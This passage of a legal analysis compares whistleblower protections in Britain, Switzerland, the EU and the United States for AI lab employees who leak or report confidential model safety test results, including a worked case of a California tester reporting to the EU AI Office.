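The Intellectual Property Office's *Government response to technical consultation on Trade Secrets Regulations* reports that civil society groups thought it unfair for companies to have years to sue over a secret when a whistleblower had three months to bring a claim. The groups suggested a one-year limit for companies, but the government considered this beyond the scope of the directive. Companies in England have six years to sue. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for the workers' limit to rise from three months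 to six.

### Lion Laboratories and unpublished test results

*Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans* (1985) is the British case closest to a leaked AI evaluation. Lion made the Intoximeter, which police used to measure alcohol in drivers' breath. Two former employees took four internal documents to the press, suggesting that the device had faults that could have led to the wrongful conviction of a significant number of drivers. Lion obtained an interim injunction against the former employees and Express Newspapers.

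The Court of Appeal lifted the injunction, although nobody disputed that the documents were confidential and that the employees had taken them without permission. Lion argued that only serious misconduct by a company could justify a breach of confidence, and the evidence showed none. Lord Justice Griffiths saw "no sensible reason" for that limit. He thought courts had usually applied the defence to companies that behaved badly only because that was the most common situation in which it arose.

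Lord Justice Stephenson distinguished what interests the public from what the public needs to know, and pointed out that newspapers profit from publishing. He accepted that some informers should go to the police or another responsible body rather than the press. But the faults affected the life and liberty of an unknown number of people, and the court did not require proof that the device had caused any wrongful convictions.

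That last point would help an AI lab employee, because a model can be dangerous before anyone has misused it. The decision also makes British law more favourable to employees than the directive's exception for wrongdoing, because a lab can lose even if it has behaved properly.

The closest AI equivalent would be a model that analyses evidence for the police. If internal tests showed that it often misidentified people, publishing the error rate would help defendants and reveal little to a rival. The Paris engineer's biological score is less similar, because publishing it could help malicious people and a confidential warning might do as much good. A judge could follow *Lion Laboratories* and still decide that the engineer should not have gone to a newspaper.

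*Lion Laboratories* also concerned only an interim injunction, so it did not settle whether the former employees would have owed damages after a trial. British law has since made such injunctions harder to get. Under section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998, a court normally cannot ban publication before trial unless the company will probably win. In *Cream Holdings v Banerjee* (2004), the House of Lords applied this rule and lifted an injunction against a newspaper that had received documents from a nightclub company's former accountant.

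### British reforms in 2025 and 2026

Recent changes have done little for AI staff. The government's *Your Whistleblowing Protections* states that the law has expressly covered disclosures about sexual harassment since April 2026. In February 2026 a minister acknowledged concerns that the whole framework might not be working well, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector*.

A broader review is under way. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026) opened a consultation that runs from 12 October 2026 to 8 January 2027. The consultation covers possible reforms to the 1996 Act and possible rewards for people who report economic crime to the Serious Fraud Office. People outside Britain could also receive these rewards. An AI lab employee might therefore be rewarded for reporting that the lab had defrauded its investors, but not for reporting that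 its model was dangerous.

### Switzerland

Swiss employees have much weaker protection. Article 321a of the Code of Obligations requires them to be loyal to their employer and keep its secrets. Part of this duty continues after they leave. The Federal Supreme Court held in 2001 that an employee should normally raise a problem with the employer first, then with an authority, and with the public only as a last resort.

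Switzerland has no general whistleblower statute for private companies. A government bill would have added rules on reporting to the Code of Obligations, but it failed in March 2020 when the lower house of parliament rejected it for the second time. A court can find a dismissal abusive, but it can award at most six months' pay in compensation and normally cannot reinstate the employee.

Criminal law poses a more serious risk. Under Article 162 of the Swiss Criminal Code, revealing a trade secret in breach of a legal or contractual duty can carry up to three years in prison if the company files a complaint. Article 273 separately punishes making a Swiss business secret available to a foreign official body or company. An engineer in the Zurich office who sends a test score to the AI Office could be accused under both.

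In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche in Basel, gave the European Commission documents about how the company sold vitamins. The Commission fined Roche for abusing its market power. A Swiss court convicted Adams of economic espionage and betraying trade secrets for the disclosure and gave him a one-year suspended sentence.

An engineer in Zurich would have some arguments that Adams lacked. Article 273 requires a sufficient connection between the secret and Switzerland, which a score that a Californian company produced in California may not have, though a result from tests in Zurich probably would. Switzerland has also been a party to the European Convention on Human Rights since November 1974, so its courts must now weigh a prosecution or dismissal against Article 10. The engineer would still take a serious risk, and should see a Swiss criminal lawyer before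 writing to Brussels.

### American immunity for confidential reports

The main American protection against a trade-secret claim is in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The Act gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a "Federal, State, or local government official" or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in court documents filed under seal.

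This immunity almost certainly does not cover disclosures to the AI Office. Because "State" appears between "Federal" and "local", it plainly refers to the American states rather than to foreign countries. A neighbouring provision likewise refers to governmental entities of the United States, a state or its subdivisions.

The words "a suspected violation of law" are broader, because they do not specify American law. An employee can therefore argue that the immunity covers telling an attorney about a suspected breach of the AI Act. The statute also does not expressly require the attorney to be American. But the attorney cannot safely forward the secret to the AI Office, because the immunity does not cover further disclosure to a foreign regulator.

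The immunity also covers indirect disclosure to American officials. An employee could give the score to California's attorney general and suggest contacting the AI Office, but the attorney general would decide whether to do so.

Even where the immunity applies, it may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee said he had taken company documents to show his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the start because it had no evidence yet about what he had taken and why. The immunity also does not cover hacking or, on its wording, a claim for breach of contract.

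### How American whistleblower rules differ

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's general whistleblower law protect some warnings about dangers that break no law. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do the same, but Congress had not passed it by July 2026. That month, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues proposed amendments to the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026).

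| | EU Whistleblower Directive | California, SB 53 | New York, Labor Law section 740 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger without a breach | Not covered | Covered if it results from a catastrophic risk | Covered if substantial and specific | Covered if substantial and specific, and the company failed to respond appropriately |
| People protected | Anyone who learns of a breach through work | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
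| Outside recipients | National authorities and EU bodies | State attorney general and federal authorities | American public bodies | American authorities and Congress |
| Disclosure to the public | In limited circumstances | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The risk must also arise in one of the ways the statute lists. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, object to this second requirement and prefer New York's wording, which does not depend on how the danger arises.

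SB 53 protects the safety staff whose reports European employers can most easily dismiss as routine work, but not an engineer in another team who finds the same score by chance. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility in this way. California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers all employees but generally requires a suspected violation of federal, state or local law.

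A broken safety promise can matter more in California than in the EU. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the policy that the lab broke in the Paris example was part of that framework, the release violated California law, and a California employee could report it as a violation.

New York's AI safety statute, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general has already asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through an anonymous portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

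The federal bill would also protect reports about security weaknesses that could let foreign countries steal model weights, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to remove the condition that the company "failed to appropriately respond" to a danger. An employer could point to any response, however superficial, and the employee would have to prove it was inadequate. Gitau and colleagues also note that the bill leaves out researchers at outside evaluation groups. The Whistleblower Directive covers many of these researchers because they work for a lab's contractors.

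None of these American laws protects an employee who goes to a newspaper. Ganz and Koch do not recommend adding such protection to state laws, because it would be unprecedented in the United States. But Gitau and Koch propose adding it to the federal bill for cases where other reports have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

### A California employee who reports to the AI Office

Suppose a safety tester in San Francisco finds the biological score. The tester sends it to the AI Office through the office's online tool, because the lab sells the model in Europe and left the score out of its documentation. Three weeks later the lab dismisses the tester for breach of confidentiality.

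The AI Office can investigate the lab, but it cannot give the tester the job back. The Whistleblower Directive protects reports to the AI Office and does not exclude people who work outside the EU. However, it relies on member states to provide remedies, and no member state has an obvious connection with a job in California.

The tester would struggle to find a court in Europe that could hear the case. EU jurisdiction rules let an employee sue a non-EU employer in the member state where the employee habitually works, but the tester works in California. An employee can also sue over the activities of the employer's European branch, but the lab's Dublin office did not employ the tester. If the tester were a French citizen, they could try Article 14 of the French Civil Code, which lets French nationals sue foreigners in France. The French court would then normally apply Californian employment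 law, because the EU's Rome I Regulation points to the law of the place where the employee habitually works.

The tester could argue that France's whistleblower rules are important enough to override Californian law. Rome I allows that argument, but it is unlikely to succeed when the job, the employer and the dismissal were all in California. Even a successful claimant might have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. Article 10 does not help either, since the United States is not a party to the Convention.

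California is therefore the best place to sue. SB 53 covers the tester's role and possibly the subject of the report, but its list of recipients does not include the AI Office. Section 1102.5 protects disclosures to "a government or law enforcement agency" without requiring that the agency be American. If the score also showed a breach of SB 53, the tester could argue that section 1102.5 protects reporting it to the AI Office. The lab would reply that the legislature meant agencies that can enforce American law. The lab's reading is more natural, although the text also permits the tester's.

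The tester would be much safer if they had also told a manager with authority to fix the problem, or California's attorney general, because either report could bring them under SB 53's protection. If the report also met the requirements of section 1102.5, California law would presume that a dismissal within 90 days was retaliation. The lab would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the tester anyway for a legitimate reason. It would argue that it dismissed them for the disclosure to a foreign regulator, and a court would have to decide whether that reason was independent of the protected report.

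The lab could also sue over the trade secret, and the federal immunity would probably not cover the message to Brussels. In theory, the tester might face a criminal investigation, because the Economic Espionage Act punishes people who pass on trade secrets knowing this will benefit a foreign government. A prosecution for a genuine safety warning seems unlikely. The tester could have avoided much of the risk by sending the AI Office only the model's name and a suggestion that it ask the lab for all biological test results.

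The tester would have one claim in Europe if the AI Office revealed their identity. Anyone, wherever they live, can sue an EU institution in the EU's courts for damage it unlawfully causes. Stanley Adams did so after his conviction, and in *Adams v Commission* (1985) the Court of Justice held that the Commission had breached its duty of confidentiality by failing to warn him that Roche was considering a prosecution. The Court made the Commission pay only half of his losses because he had also been careless. A Californian tester could rely on the same duty, but the Commission would pay the compensation, not the lab.

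If the lab has signed the Code of Practice, the AI Office can also ask why the lab dismissed someone for giving a regulator information about systemic risks. That question might embarrass the lab into settling, but the tester has no right to a settlement.

### What an American contract changes

American employment is usually "at will", meaning an employer can dismiss someone for any reason that is not illegal, or for no reason. A French employee who falls outside the whistleblower law can still make the lab justify the dismissal, while a Californian employee in that position often has no claim.

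Many American contracts also send disputes to private arbitration, and courts generally enforce these clauses. The federal bill would stop companies from using them against whistleblowers. Like Article 24 of the Whistleblower Directive, it would also prevent contracts from waiving whistleblower rights, but only for the disclosures the bill covers. SB 53 already forbids labs from using contracts to prevent the reports it protects, and federal securities rules forbid agreements that impede reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. None of these rules clearly releases an employee from a promise not to disclose information to the AI Office.

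The contract can also make dismissal very expensive for the employee. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. American law is unclear on whether a whistleblower can recover unvested shares. Staff on work visas may also have to leave the United States within about 60 days of losing their job. Moving back to Paris would not bring the American job under French law.

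An American contract changes much less for someone who works in the EU. If the Paris engineer's contract specified Californian law, Rome I would still preserve the mandatory protections of French law. The engineer could also sue in France, because an employer cannot use a clause signed before the dispute to force an employee to litigate in California. The same normally applies to a Paris employee on a temporary assignment in San Francisco. If the move becomes permanent, the employee will probably lose French protection, even if their work stays the same.
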